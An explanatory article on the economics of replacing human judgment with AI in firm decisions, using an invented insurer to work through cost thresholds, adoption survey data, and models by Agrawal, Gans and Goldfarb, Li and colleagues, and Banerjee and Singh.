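# Why Firms Replace Human Judgment with AI: Economic Models and How to Test Them

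## What it means for a firm to automate a decision

A firm automates a decision when it lets a computer system, instead of an employee, decide individual cases, such as who gets a loan, which applicant gets an interview, what a hotel room costs tonight, or whether an insurer pays a claim. Firms did this with fixed rules long before they had artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a bank that refused every applicant below a certain credit score took that decision away from its branch managers. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data instead of following a rule written by a programmer, lets firms automate cases too varied for fixed rules. Economists treat automation as a choice by the firm. They ask what a person adds to the decision and what that person costs, who should make the final decision, and who bears the loss when it is wrong.

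### The parts of a decision

The example here is an invented insurer with illustrative numbers. A household claims $5,000 for water damage. To decide, the insurer needs data: the policy, photographs of the ceiling, the plumber's invoice and the household's earlier claims. From the data it predicts the probability that the claim is fraudulent. Prediction has its statistical meaning here, which *Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2019) defines as using existing data to fill in missing information. That information can be about something that has already happened, such as whether the household filed an honest claim.

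To decide whether to pay a claim, the insurer needs judgment as well as a probability of fraud. Judgment means working out what each possible outcome of the decision is worth. Suppose that paying a fraudulent claim loses $5,000, refusing an honest one loses an amount C, and the two correct decisions lose nothing. If r is the probability of fraud, paying has an expected loss of 5,000 × r and refusing has an expected loss of C × (1 − r), so the insurer should refuse only when r is greater than C / (5,000 + C). If the insurer counts only its own legal fees and lost customers, and puts C at $5,000, it refuses whenever r is above 0.5. If it also counts $10,000 of harm to a family that cannot repair its house, C is $15,000 and the threshold rises to 0.75. The insurer would then pay a claim with r = 0.6, which it would refuse under the first valuation.

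Doctors face a similar calculation when a scan suggests disease. Agrawal and colleagues point out that somebody must weigh the harm of a needless biopsy against the harm of a missed cancer before deciding what probability of disease justifies a biopsy, and that the answer may depend on the doctor's sense of the patient.

The fourth part is action, which follows judgment. The insurer transfers the money or sends a letter of refusal. The last part is responsibility for the result. Somebody has to answer the household's appeal and the regulator's questions, and somebody has to pay if a court finds the refusal unlawful. Software can take over work in the first four parts, but responsibility does not necessarily move with the work. Much of the economics of automation depends on what happens when software does the work and a person or firm remains responsible for the result.

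### Advice, approval and acting alone

In the mildest arrangement, the system only gives advice. It reports that r is 0.6, and a claims handler decides. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a car that warns the driver of a vehicle in the blind spot but doesn't steer. They also discuss bail, where US law requires a judge to decide whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. In simulations that they cite, better predictions of who would flee or reoffend could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime, but only if judges acted on the predictions.

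At the next level of automation, the system prepares the action and a person approves it. It might draft a refusal letter, for example, which the handler approves by pressing a button. Google's Smart Reply, which offers Gmail users three possible answers to a message, works this way. Within weeks of Google making it a default in 2018, it accounted for 10 percent of all Gmail replies. Agrawal and colleagues point out that Smart Reply automates the whole of an executive assistant's decision, because the assistant drafts replies for somebody else to send. A loan clerk who sends her own replies still has a decision to make. The degree of automation therefore depends on the particular decision and job, so it can't be determined from the product alone.

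In full automation, the AI system decides and acts, and no person reviews the case. The mining company Rio Tinto came close to this in the remote Pilbara region of Australia. It first had people drive its trucks from offices in Perth, and in 2016 it deployed dozens of self-driving trucks. According to Agrawal and colleagues, full automation requires that people can specify in advance the desired action for every prediction the machine might make. This is easier in a closed mine, where few unexpected things happen, than on a public road.

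Automation is partial when the AI system decides some cases, or does some of the steps, and people do the rest. Advice and approval are both forms of partial automation, and so is dividing cases by type, as when the insurer lets the system pay claims below $1,000 and sends the others to handlers.

Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2019 about machines that predict. Firms now also buy AI agents, which Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe in *An Economy of AI Agents* as systems that take a general instruction, form a plan and carry it out. An agent at the insurer could request the plumber's invoice, search the household's earlier claims, write the letter and make the payment. A handler who gives approval only at the end also approves many smaller choices they never saw, including which data to collect.

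Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over it, and it passes to whoever or whatever others follow without checking. Suppose the insurer's rules require a handler to decide every refusal, and she receives 400 prepared refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If she signs whatever arrives, she keeps the formal authority but the system has the real authority. A handler who expects to sign anyway also has little reason to study the file. A manager, on the other hand, can retain some real authority over refusals that no person reviewed if she regularly examines a sample of fully automated refusals and changes the threshold when she dislikes what she finds.

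### The economic vocabulary

Economists describe much of this with a principal and an agent. The principal wants something done, and the agent does it on the principal's behalf, often knowing more about the work and sometimes wanting something different. The insurer's owners are principals and the claims handler is their agent; Hadfield and Koh apply the same pair of terms to the designer of an AI system and the system itself. (An "AI agent" in the software industry's sense is a kind of product, whether or not anyone is thinking about principals.)

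Two inputs are substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it raises that demand. London taxi drivers used to spend two to four years learning the city's streets, and a route-finding app substitutes for that knowledge. A device that tells a brain surgeon during an operation whether tissue is cancerous complements the surgeon's skill. Both examples come from Agrawal and colleagues, who expect cheap machine prediction to replace human prediction and, depending on the job, to raise or lower the value of the related human work.

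Marginal cost is the cost of handling one more case. For a human reviewer it is mostly wages for the minutes spent, and for an AI system it is mostly computing. The AI system's marginal cost is usually lower, but it is not zero. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in five respondents told the consultancy McKinsey that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. A firm that compares only these marginal costs leaves out the cost of mistakes.

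A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing its own choice alone. Two insurers that have both dropped human review may be in equilibrium because either would earn less if it alone restored review, even if both would earn more had they both kept it. An external cost is a loss that a firm's decision causes and others bear. In the water-damage claim, the external cost was the family's $10,000 loss, and leaving it out lowered the threshold for refusal from 0.75 to 0.5.

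### How a decision differs from a routine task

Firms automated routine office tasks long ago, such as copying a policy number from a claim form into a database. Unlike deciding the claim, copying the number has a clear right answer that is easy to check, and a mistake takes only a few minutes to fix.

A single error can be expensive, and people outside the firm may bear much of the expense. Errors can also stay hidden. An honest household whose claim is refused may pay for the repair itself without complaining, and its file then looks the same as that of a fraudster who gave up. A fraudulent claim that the insurer paid looks like an honest one. An insurer that estimates its error rate from complaints will therefore count too few errors, and it may learn of the rest years later from a lawsuit or an audit, or never. A single system that decides every claim can also repeat the same mistake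 thousands of times.

The deeper difficulty is specifying the objective. For the policy number, "copy it correctly" is a complete instruction. For claims, the insurer might tell the system to minimise payments while keeping complaints below some level, and the easiest way to do that would be to refuse people who seldom complain, which no manager wanted but none had ruled out. Hadfield and Koh compare this with a problem in the economics of contracts, which are always incomplete because the parties cannot write down what should happen in every situation. The designer of an AI system likewise cannot specify a reward that covers everything, so in their view we cannot be sure what the system is optimising, even when we know it is optimising something.

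Engineers can avoid writing down the objective by training a machine on the recorded choices of human operators until it predicts what a person would have done. Agrawal and colleagues describe self-driving vehicles and cleaning robots that learned this way. But an insurer that trains a system on its handlers' old decisions will teach it their mistakes along with their good sense, because the old files do not mark which refusals were wrong.

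### How far firms had gone by late 2026

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on who is asking. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

The broadest source for the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau splits a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business is asked to respond once every twelve weeks (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10 percent for a set of additional AI questions between November 2025 and February 2026, which still produced about 117,000 responses.

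Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks, and then it began asking about use in any business function. The programmer Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that, among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 percent said yes in September 2025 under the old wording and around 30 percent in February 2026 under the new one. These two figures are not comparable because the question changed. Under the new wording, the share rose from around 30 percent in February to a six-survey average of 40.7 percent by October.

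In the first survey under the new wording, 17.3 percent of businesses of all sizes said they used AI, according to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organisation in Washington. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share in early May 2026 at 19.8 percent overall and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, the invented insurer's sector. In the newest figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 24.2 percent of the businesses that responded between 19 October and 1 November 2026 said yes, down from 24.6 percent in the previous survey, while "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent. On 19 October, following an executive order, the Bureau had replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence". The new name may have confused people, though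 nobody has established that, and a different panel was answering.

McKinsey's figures are much higher. Its online survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 participants in 97 countries, 36 percent of them from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. Nearly nine in ten reported regular use of AI in at least one business function. Tinkoff and colleagues define agents as systems, built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow by themselves. Among respondents from the large organisations, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling such agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. Only 37 percent of all respondents said AI had any effect on operating profit (earnings before interest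 and taxes), about the same as in 2025. These are shares of people describing their employers, not shares of firms, so the 40 percent who report scaling agents is not comparable with the 40.7 percent of large American employers that use AI for any purpose.

Much of the gap between the two surveys comes from whom they count. The Census figures give a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank. When Bonney and colleagues weight firms by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the share using AI rises from 18 to 32 percent. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Goldman Sachs found 86 percent among 2,473 alumni of its own training programme for small businesses, but this group does not represent small businesses in general, as The Tribune's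 *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) acknowledges. Respondents may also be wrong about their own firms. EIG (2026) warns that some workers use AI inside specialised software without knowing it.

None of these figures shows who holds authority over decisions. An insurer that uses AI to polish its emails and an insurer whose system refuses claims unaided would both answer yes to the Census question. The additional questions give a little more detail. Bonney and colleagues find that 66 percent of AI-using firms say they use it solely to augment tasks, and that among firms which have replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent did so for only a small number. These answers don't establish that people still make the decisions, because the handler with 72 seconds per refusal would count as augmented too. McKinsey asked whether organisations had determined how and when a person must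 validate a model's output, which concerns formal authority but not whether the validator actually reads the output.

Often the firm has not allocated the authority at all. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI, while about 41 percent of individuals in a separate survey reported using generative AI for work. The surveys cover different populations, which explains some of the gap, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds workers using AI in firms that have not formally adopted it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, around 74 percent of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on employees' use of it. If a claims handler at such a firm pastes a file into a chatbot and follows its answer, she hands over real authority that her employer never decided to delegate.

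## When it is cheaper to drop the human

A firm that looks only at its costs keeps a person on a decision as long as the mistakes that person prevents would cost more than the person does. Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that the invented insurer decides 100,000 claims a year. It costs $1 for the AI system to read a claim and $40 for a handler to review one. A wrong decision costs $500 on average, whether the insurer pays a fraudster or refuses an honest household. The $5,000 water-damage claim was larger than most. Handlers err on 4 percent of all claims, ordinary or hard. The AI system errs on 2 percent of ordinary claims, which are 80 percent of the total, and on 22 percent of hard ones, where, for example, the invoice might contradict the photographs. For now, the insurer bears the whole loss from every error.

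| Who decides | AI reading | Human review | Loss from errors | Total per claim | Errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers only | $0 | $40 | $20 | $60 | 4,000 |
| AI system only | $1 | $0 | $30 | $31 | 6,000 |
| AI system on ordinary claims, handlers on hard ones | $1 | $8 | $12 | $21 | 2,400 |

Replacing every handler saves the insurer $2.9 million a year, even though wrong decisions rise by half. Keeping handlers for the hard claims saves another $1 million and produces the fewest errors. Partial automation works only if the system can identify the hard claims. If it sent a random 20 percent of claims to handlers, the cost would be $37 per claim, which is more than with no handlers. The handlers would spend most of their time on claims that the system already decides well.

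### The threshold for hard claims

By the time the insurer chooses who decides a hard claim, it has already paid $1 to have the system read it, so that dollar doesn't affect the choice. Let p be the AI error rate, q the human error rate, h the cost of human review and L the loss per error. Leaving the claim to the system costs p × L, and giving it to a handler costs h + q × L. The insurer saves money by dropping the human when p × L < h + q × L, or, after dividing by L, when

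p < q + h / L.

With the insurer's numbers, the threshold is 0.04 + 40/500 = 0.12. The system errs on 22 percent of hard claims, so using it costs an average of $110 per hard claim, compared with $60 for a handler, and the insurer keeps the handlers.

The threshold is eight percentage points above the handlers' error rate, so even a firm that bears all the losses will replace people with a less accurate system if it saves more on review than it loses through extra errors. If the next version of the system errs on 11 percent of hard claims, the insurer would drop the handlers. Each year it would save $800,000 on review and lose $700,000 more to errors, for a net gain of $100,000 and 1,400 more wrong decisions.

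Higher wages raise the threshold. If a review cost $60, the threshold would be 16 percent, and above $90 it would be cheaper to let the present system decide the hard claims alone, even with no improvement in its accuracy. More expensive errors lower the threshold, because review then costs little compared with the loss it might prevent. The threshold is 4.8 percent where an error costs $5,000, as in the water-damage claim, so the system has to be almost as accurate as a handler. It rises to 24 percent where an error costs $200, which is one reason for an insurer to let a system decide small claims alone.

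The formula leaves out claim volume because every term is a cost per claim. Volume matters once the firm also pays a fixed cost to connect the system to the claims database, rewrite procedures and keep everything working. Moving from handlers only to the mixed arrangement saves $39 per claim. If integration costs $1 million a year, the insurer needs about 26,000 claims a year to recover it, and a rival with 10,000 claims a year would keep using only handlers even if it could buy the same software.

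Some fixed costs, such as extra testing before the system may decide hard claims alone, apply only to those claims. If these costs total F a year for N hard claims, the rule becomes p < q + h / L − F / (N × L). With F at $400,000 and N at 20,000, the threshold falls from 12 to 8 percent. An insurer with ten times as many hard claims and the same F would have a threshold of 11.6 percent.

### Choosing how accurate a system to buy

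The insurer has so far taken the system's accuracy as given. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat accuracy as something the firm buys. The firm starts from a general-purpose model and pays to train it further on its own task, which engineers call fine-tuning. In slightly simplified notation, the total cost of the task is

W × (1 − d × s(a)) + K(a).

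W is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, and d is the share of the work that this kind of software could do at all. The firm chooses the accuracy a. A system of that accuracy saves a share s(a) of the work it could do and costs K(a). Part of K is fixed, mainly the pay of the engineers who build and maintain the system. The rest rises with the amount of training data, the computing used in training, and how much the system is used. Accuracy becomes expensive because each further improvement takes more resources than the last. This pattern follows from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's errors and its size, data and training.

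Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate how much labour an AI system saves at a given accuracy. The system removes part of the uncertainty about the right answer, and a person then reduces it further, to the level a typical worker would leave. For example, a claim might start with 1 bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss. A handler working alone would reduce it to 0.2 bits, and the system would reduce it to 0.4. The system would have done (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.2), or 75 percent, of the work, so the handler would need a quarter of the usual time.

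This assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty removed. Li and colleagues support the assumption with experiments on reaction times, reading times and simple choices. Those experiments are weak evidence for how long somebody needs to work through a claims file, especially if she has to redo the system's part before she can trust it.

Savings rise roughly in proportion to the uncertainty removed, while the cost of removing it rises faster and faster. The firm therefore improves the system's accuracy until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in wages. If that happens before the system reaches human accuracy, partial automation is cheapest. If every improvement up to human accuracy saves more than it costs, the firm automates fully. If the fixed cost alone exceeds everything the firm could save, it does not automate.

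Li and colleagues calibrated the model for computer vision, software that classifies images. They used 420 visual tasks, such as screening baggage, from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They asked 3,778 people who knew the occupations how often workers make mistakes, and how often a worker would be wrong if guessing blindfolded. They used the language model GPT-4o to estimate how many separate classifications each task involves and how many possible answers each has, and five researchers checked the estimates. To find the cost of accuracy, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image model in 80 settings.

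Their estimates show how quickly the returns diminish. For a task with two possible answers, a small training set-up saves 80.4 percent of the labour. A set-up with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large saves 91.1 percent. With 500 possible answers, the same expansion raises the saving from 35.1 to 75.1 percent.

The fixed cost of a purpose-built system, taken from an IBM forecasting project and adjusted to 2024 prices, is about $3.5 million over five years. To recover that, a firm has to save roughly $700,000 a year on a single task. The invented insurer spends $800,000 a year reviewing hard claims, so it would barely recover the cost even if the system replaced all of that review.

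Scale therefore dominates the results. When each firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for only 10.8 percent of the pay that goes to vision tasks: 8.4 percent through partial automation and 2.4 percent through full automation. When one supplier serves everybody in the economy who does the same task, the total is 99.6 percent, and full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points of it. (Vision tasks are a small part of all work, so even this is less than 4 percent of total US pay.)

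Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run arrangement, not only a stage on the way to full automation. Their numbers support this mainly for firms that build their own systems. They call the economy-wide case an upper bound and note that shared services for particular industries are mostly not available yet. But sharing a system within narrow industry groups, which they consider realistic in the near term, already brings the total to 96.7 percent.

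In their model, unlike the insurer's, the firm also never accepts worse decisions than a typical worker makes, because a person removes whatever uncertainty the system leaves. Li and colleagues argue that less capable systems probably can't replace workers, but the insurer's threshold suggests that they could.

For the insurer, cutting the system's error rate on hard claims from 22 to 12 percent is worth nothing, because handlers would still decide those claims. Below 12 percent, each further percentage point cut is worth $100,000 a year. Suppose a supplier offers an error rate of 10 percent for $100,000 a year, 7 percent for $300,000 or 4 percent for $900,000. After paying the supplier, the insurer would gain $100,000 a year from the 10 percent system and $200,000 from the 7 percent system, but lose $100,000 on the 4 percent system, which matches its handlers' accuracy. It buys the 7 percent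 system, drops the handlers and makes 600 more wrong decisions a year. The rising cost of accuracy therefore leads to full automation at less than human accuracy, whereas in Li and colleagues' model it keeps people at work.

### What cheaper prediction does to the demand for labour

Both models hold the amount and kind of work fixed. Agrawal and colleagues describe four direct effects of cheaper prediction on labour, only some of which reduce the demand for people.

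Software replaces people in making predictions, including in work that few would have called prediction. Recruiters, for example, have to guess from résumés and interviews which applicants will perform best. In law, Kira Systems sells software that finds the relevant clauses in contracts, and Blue J Legal sells software that predicts how a court would treat a taxpayer's income. Blue J Legal says its predictions are 90 percent accurate. A lawyer still makes the decision in both cases.

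Automating the prediction can also make it worthwhile to automate the decision. If a car detects a likely collision a fraction of a second sooner than its driver would, the early detection helps little unless the car also brakes by itself. Speed matters less for most insurance claims, so this effect is probably weaker there.

A prediction can instead make the person who decides more productive, as it does for the brain surgeon whose device identifies cancerous tissue. If the insurer's system summarizes the file for the handler, and this cuts the cost of review from $40 to $30 and the handler's error rate from 4 to 3 percent, the threshold falls from 12 to 9 percent. The system then has to be more accurate before it is worth replacing the handler.

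The fourth effect is that better prediction makes new decisions possible. An insurer that could predict burst pipes might start deciding which houses to inspect. Either people or machines could do the new work. Agrawal and colleagues found few real examples in 2019.

Automation can also affect workers indirectly. Agrawal and colleagues cite automated translation on an online trading platform, which increased international trade and so affected the people working on both sides of it. Cheaper claims handling might similarly let the insurer lower its premiums and sell more policies. But in the mixed arrangement only one claim in five reaches a handler, so the number of claims would have to grow fivefold to keep the same number of handlers busy.

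Agrawal and colleagues do not predict whether the net effect is positive or negative, and they expect it to vary between industries. Among several hundred AI start-ups they followed at a programme in Toronto, they saw very few building products that unambiguously replaced labour. This observation predates today's AI agents, so it is weak evidence about what suppliers are building now.

### The Human-AI Substitution Principle

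Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, propose a general condition for replacing an employee. A firm that minimises its costs, adjusted for risk, replaces a person with an AI system if and only if

cost of AI + λ × risk of AI < cost of human + λ × risk of human.

Here λ is the weight the firm gives to risk. The human's risk includes errors, absence and resignation. The AI system's risk is a weighted sum of unreliability, legal and regulatory exposure, and damage to the firm's reputation.

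The principle holds because moving a small share of a task from the person to the system changes the firm's total cost by that share times the difference between the two sides. The move therefore saves money exactly when the left side is smaller. With the error rate as the risk and λ at $500, a hard claim costs the insurer about $110 on the left and $60 on the right, as before. The principle is close to a definition of cost minimisation, and it is useful mainly as a reminder that a cheap and accurate system can still be a bad purchase if regulators or customers would punish the firm for using it.

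Banerjee and Singh also make three assumptions about costs. First, the running cost of AI rises with its capability no faster than wages rise with skill. Second, the training cost per use approaches zero as the number of uses grows. Third, coordination costs rise with the number of management layers no faster for AI than for people. They present these as premises that may fail in some organisations. The replacement condition would hold without them.

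In the calibration by Li and colleagues, sharing the cost of training raises the share of pay for vision tasks that is worth automating from 10.8 to 99.6 percent, which supports that part of the argument. But the assumption about running costs has limits, because when a firm trains its own system, total cost can rise faster with capability than wages do, even if running costs hardly change.

In the model, workers above some level of skill become more vulnerable to replacement because they are paid more. This result assumes that a worker's risk stays constant as skill rises, so skill only adds to cost. But if an expert handler costs $50 per claim and errs on only 1 percent, the insurer pays $55 in total instead of $60. The insurer would then replace her only if the AI's error rate were below 11 percent, so she is slightly safer than her cheaper colleagues.

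Banerjee and Singh also predict that workforces will change in sudden jumps. With linear costs and no other constraints, it is cheapest to give a whole task to either humans or AI, and to switch completely when the inequality reverses. They acknowledge that nonlinear costs or other constraints could make the change gradual.

Differences between cases could also make the switch gradual. The insurer's hard claims would all move to the system at once only if it were equally likely to err on each of them. If its error rates were spread evenly from 10 to 34 percent, with the same average of 22, the system would already be the cheaper choice for one hard claim in twelve. Each one-percentage-point drop in its error rates across all hard claims would then move about one more claim in twenty-four to the system.

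Banerjee and Singh list seven predictions and data that could test them. One is that regulatory approval, such as US clearance of an AI diagnostic tool, should cause a burst of adoption because it suddenly reduces legal risk. Another is that large firms should replace people earlier because they spread the cost of training over more uses. Li and colleagues' model also implies earlier adoption by large firms, so observing this would not favour one model over the other.

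The weights on the different risks are the hardest part to test. Banerjee and Singh suggest inferring them from firms' past adoption decisions. But weights fitted to those decisions cannot also be used to test whether the decisions follow the principle. That test would need independent measures, such as audited error rates or the price of liability insurance, which Banerjee and Singh also suggest.

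### What a cost comparison leaves out

Every version of the comparison needs error rates, and complaints reveal only some of the errors. If only a third of mistakes come to light, for handlers and the system alike, this has the same effect as dividing L by three. The insurer would then drop its handlers whenever the system's true error rate was below 28 percent. The present system, with an error rate of 22 percent, would take over hard claims even though handlers decide them for $50 less. Losses that fall on others distort the choice in the same way. The human error rate can also change after automation, since reviewers who seldom find a mistake may stop paying attention.

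Averages don't show whether errors are spread out or happen all at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in the system causes 50,000 wrong decisions. That adds an expected $2.50 per claim, so the mixed arrangement is still the cheapest. But in the year of the fault, the insurer loses $25 million, more than it would spend on deciding every claim by hand for four years.

The comparison also assumes that the firm can reverse its choice. Banerjee and Singh find that a firm does not go back to people once AI is cheaper, but they assume that AI costs never rise and switching costs are negligible. An insurer that has dismissed its handlers would have to recruit and train new ones. Until then it depends on its AI supplier. Unless other suppliers kept the price down, that supplier could raise the price of reading an ordinary claim from $1 to almost $50 before handlers became cheaper.

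Setting the loss per error, L, takes human judgment, because the formula can't supply it. Somebody had to decide that paying a fraudster and refusing an honest household both count as a $500 loss. If the insurer valued a wrongful refusal at $2,000, it would need a different threshold for refusals than for payments, and handlers would decide more of the refusals. The formula also represents a handler only by her $40 cost and 4 percent error rate, so it leaves out the value of her noticing that a refusal would do unusual harm to a particular family.

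## Which human judgment gains or loses value as AI improves

When a claims handler notices that refusing a claim would do unusual harm to a family, her value to the insurer depends on what the AI system would have done without her. Her value therefore changes as the system improves, even if she stays the same. Economists have modelled this in several ways and reached different conclusions, partly because they mean different things by judgment.

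### Hidden opportunities and hidden costs

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) starts with a choice between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky one, which pays R if the state of the world is good and r if it is bad. The two states are equally likely. At the invented insurer, the safe action might be to send an inspector to look at a suspicious claim, and the risky action to pay the claim at once, which works out well only if the household is honest. With illustrative payoffs of S = 6, R = 10 and r = 0, the insurer sends the inspector, because that pays 6 and paying the claim at once is worth only 5 on average.

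Now suppose an AI system reveals the true state with probability e. When it does, the insurer pays at once in the good state, for a payoff of 10, and sends the inspector in the bad state, for a payoff of 6. Its expected payoff rises from 6 to 6 + 2e. Its payoff also varies more, because better prediction leads it to take the risky action more often.

Judgment matters because R is only an average. With probability ρ/2 there is a hidden opportunity that raises R by Δ, and with the same probability a hidden cost that lowers it by Δ. If ρ = 0.4 and Δ = 5, paying an honest household at once is worth 15 in a fifth of cases, 5 in another fifth and 10 in the rest. The opportunity might be that the household is about to choose an insurer for its family business. The cost might be that several flats share the burst pipe, and the neighbours would treat a quick payment as an admission that the insurer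 owes them money too. When there is an opportunity or a hidden cost, a handler spots the opportunity with probability g and the cost with probability b.

Without any prediction, when a handler spots an opportunity, paying at once is worth (15 + 0)/2 = 7.5 on average, which is 1.5 more than sending the inspector. Opportunities arise a fifth of the time, so a handler who never misses one adds 0.3 to the average payoff. Spotting hidden costs adds nothing, because the insurer would send the inspector anyway.

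With perfect prediction, the insurer pays every honest household at once, so it collects the 15 whether or not anyone noticed the opportunity. But a handler who spots a hidden cost can replace an immediate payment worth 5 with an inspection worth 6. She gains 1 in a fifth of the good states, which are half of all cases, so she adds 0.1 on average.

Between these extremes, the expected payoff is

e × [½ × (R + b × ½ρ × (S − R + Δ)) + ½ × S] + (1 − e) × [S + g × ½ρ × (½ × (R + Δ) + ½ × r − S)].

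Differentiating with respect to e and g shows how the value of spotting opportunities changes as prediction improves:

−½ρ × (½ × (R + Δ) + ½ × r − S) = −0.2 × 1.5 = −0.3.

Doing the same with e and b gives the change for hidden costs:

¼ρ × (S − R + Δ) = 0.1 × 1 = +0.1.

Agrawal and colleagues print ½ρ in the second expression. This omits the one-half chance that the state is good and would give 0.2. The sign is still right, and a later proof in the same paper uses ¼ρ.

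| How often the system reveals the state (e) | Value of never missing an opportunity | Value of never missing a hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.300 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Three quarters of the time | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Always | 0 | 0.100 |

Better prediction is therefore a substitute for spotting opportunities and a complement to spotting hidden costs. The judgment of a handler who is equally good at both falls in value overall, from 0.3 to 0.1. According to Agrawal and colleagues, such all-round judgment gains value only if S − r is greater than 2 × (R − S), so the possible loss from the risky action has to be large compared with the possible gain. In this example, S − r is 6 and 2 × (R − S) is 8. If paying a fraudster at once cost the insurer 2.5 instead of nothing, S − r would rise to 8.5 and all-round judgment would gain a little value.

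The result also depends on the assumption that a firm with no further information chooses the safe action. An insurer that normally pays unless something looks wrong has the opposite default. If r were 4, paying at once would be worth 7 on average and would be the default. A handler who never missed a hidden cost would then add 0.3 without prediction and only 0.1 with perfect prediction, so better prediction would make her less valuable. A firm therefore has to know its default action before using the model to decide which staff to keep.

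### When it pays to settle the judgment in advance

In that model, a person either notices a hidden feature or doesn't. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats judgment as a slower process, in which a person has to think through each possible state to find out whether the risky action would yield R or r. This thinking delays the decision, which reduces its value.

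Suppose the payoffs are the same, but there are now two equally likely states, and in each the risky action has an even chance of paying R. Thinking through one state reduces the decision's value by a fifth. If the system reveals the state, the person thinks about that one alone and expects 0.8 × (10 + 6)/2 = 6.4, which is better than the safe 6. Without prediction, she might spend her time on a state that never occurs. Thinking about one state would give her 5.4 and being ready to think about both would give her about 5, so she does better to take the safe action without thinking. Prediction and judgment are complements here because prediction gives her a reason to use her judgment. They become substitutes only if thinking through a state reduces the decision's value by less than about 6 percent, because she would then consider both states even without a prediction.

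Real decisions involve many more states. Agrawal and colleagues suggest, and label it speculation, that firms will sort these states by how often they occur. In the most common states, somebody already knows the best action, so an engineer can program it. In the rarest, the system cannot tell one state from another, so an engineer can program a default action. People handle the states in between, which the system can recognise but for which nobody has worked out the best action in advance.

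Suppose the insurer gets 2,000 claims a year for burst pipes in empty holiday homes and five a year for leaks from a neighbour's aquarium. Developing and testing a rule for one kind of claim costs $8,000, and having a handler judge a claim costs $40. The rule therefore pays for itself after 200 claims, which takes a little over a month for holiday homes and 40 years for aquariums. But the holiday-home rule is useless until the system can reliably recognise those claims. Better prediction can therefore first create work for handlers by picking out claims that used to get the default treatment. It can then remove that work where the claims are common enough to justify a rule. Whether handlers gain or lose overall depends on which happens faster.

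Agrawal and colleagues also conclude from the rare states that the most complex tasks may be easier to automate than moderately complex ones, because a default needs no judgment. This holds only if people can't tell the rare states apart either. The insurer's handlers often can, so they still decide the hard claims.

The two 2018 papers reach different conclusions about what kind of prediction suits people with good judgment. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a designer can make a system report good news more often by accepting that it will be wrong more often. If the hidden features are large enough, this is worthwhile when somebody is good at spotting hidden costs, because her judgment limits the damage. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, better judgment makes accuracy more valuable relative to frequency. A firm would need to know which kind of judgment its staff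 have before applying either result.

### Better tools and judgment fixed beforehand

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) describe a worker who improves a task in rounds. In each round, she notices something to improve with probability γ, which they call opportunity judgment. She then tries to make the improvement. If she succeeds, she recognises and captures its value with probability α, which they call payoff judgment. The task ends when she notices nothing more to improve.

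Opportunity judgment here means seeing that there is more to do, which differs from spotting a hidden opportunity in the 2018 model. Its value rises as tools improve, whereas the value of spotting a hidden opportunity falls in the 2018 model. Better tools always raise the value of opportunity judgment because they make each improvement a person notices easier to carry out or more likely to succeed. They usually raise the value of payoff judgment too, but a very convenient tool might lead people to cut their own effort so much that they succeed less often, which would lower the value of payoff judgment.

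Agrawal and colleagues' best evidence for separating these skills is an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024), who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger debaters improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as skill in carrying out the work and the other categories as judgment, but the experiment did not measure the two separately.

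Full automation requires the firm to fix both kinds of judgment beforehand, in code, training data or rules. Suppose the automated system keeps a share x of the worker's ability to notice improvements and a share y of her ability to capture their value. Let δ be the weight on a gain one round later, M_A the system's expected net gain from each improvement it notices, and M_H the worker's. In slightly simplified notation, automation pays when

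x × (1 − δγ) / (1 − δxγ) × M_A / M_H > 1.

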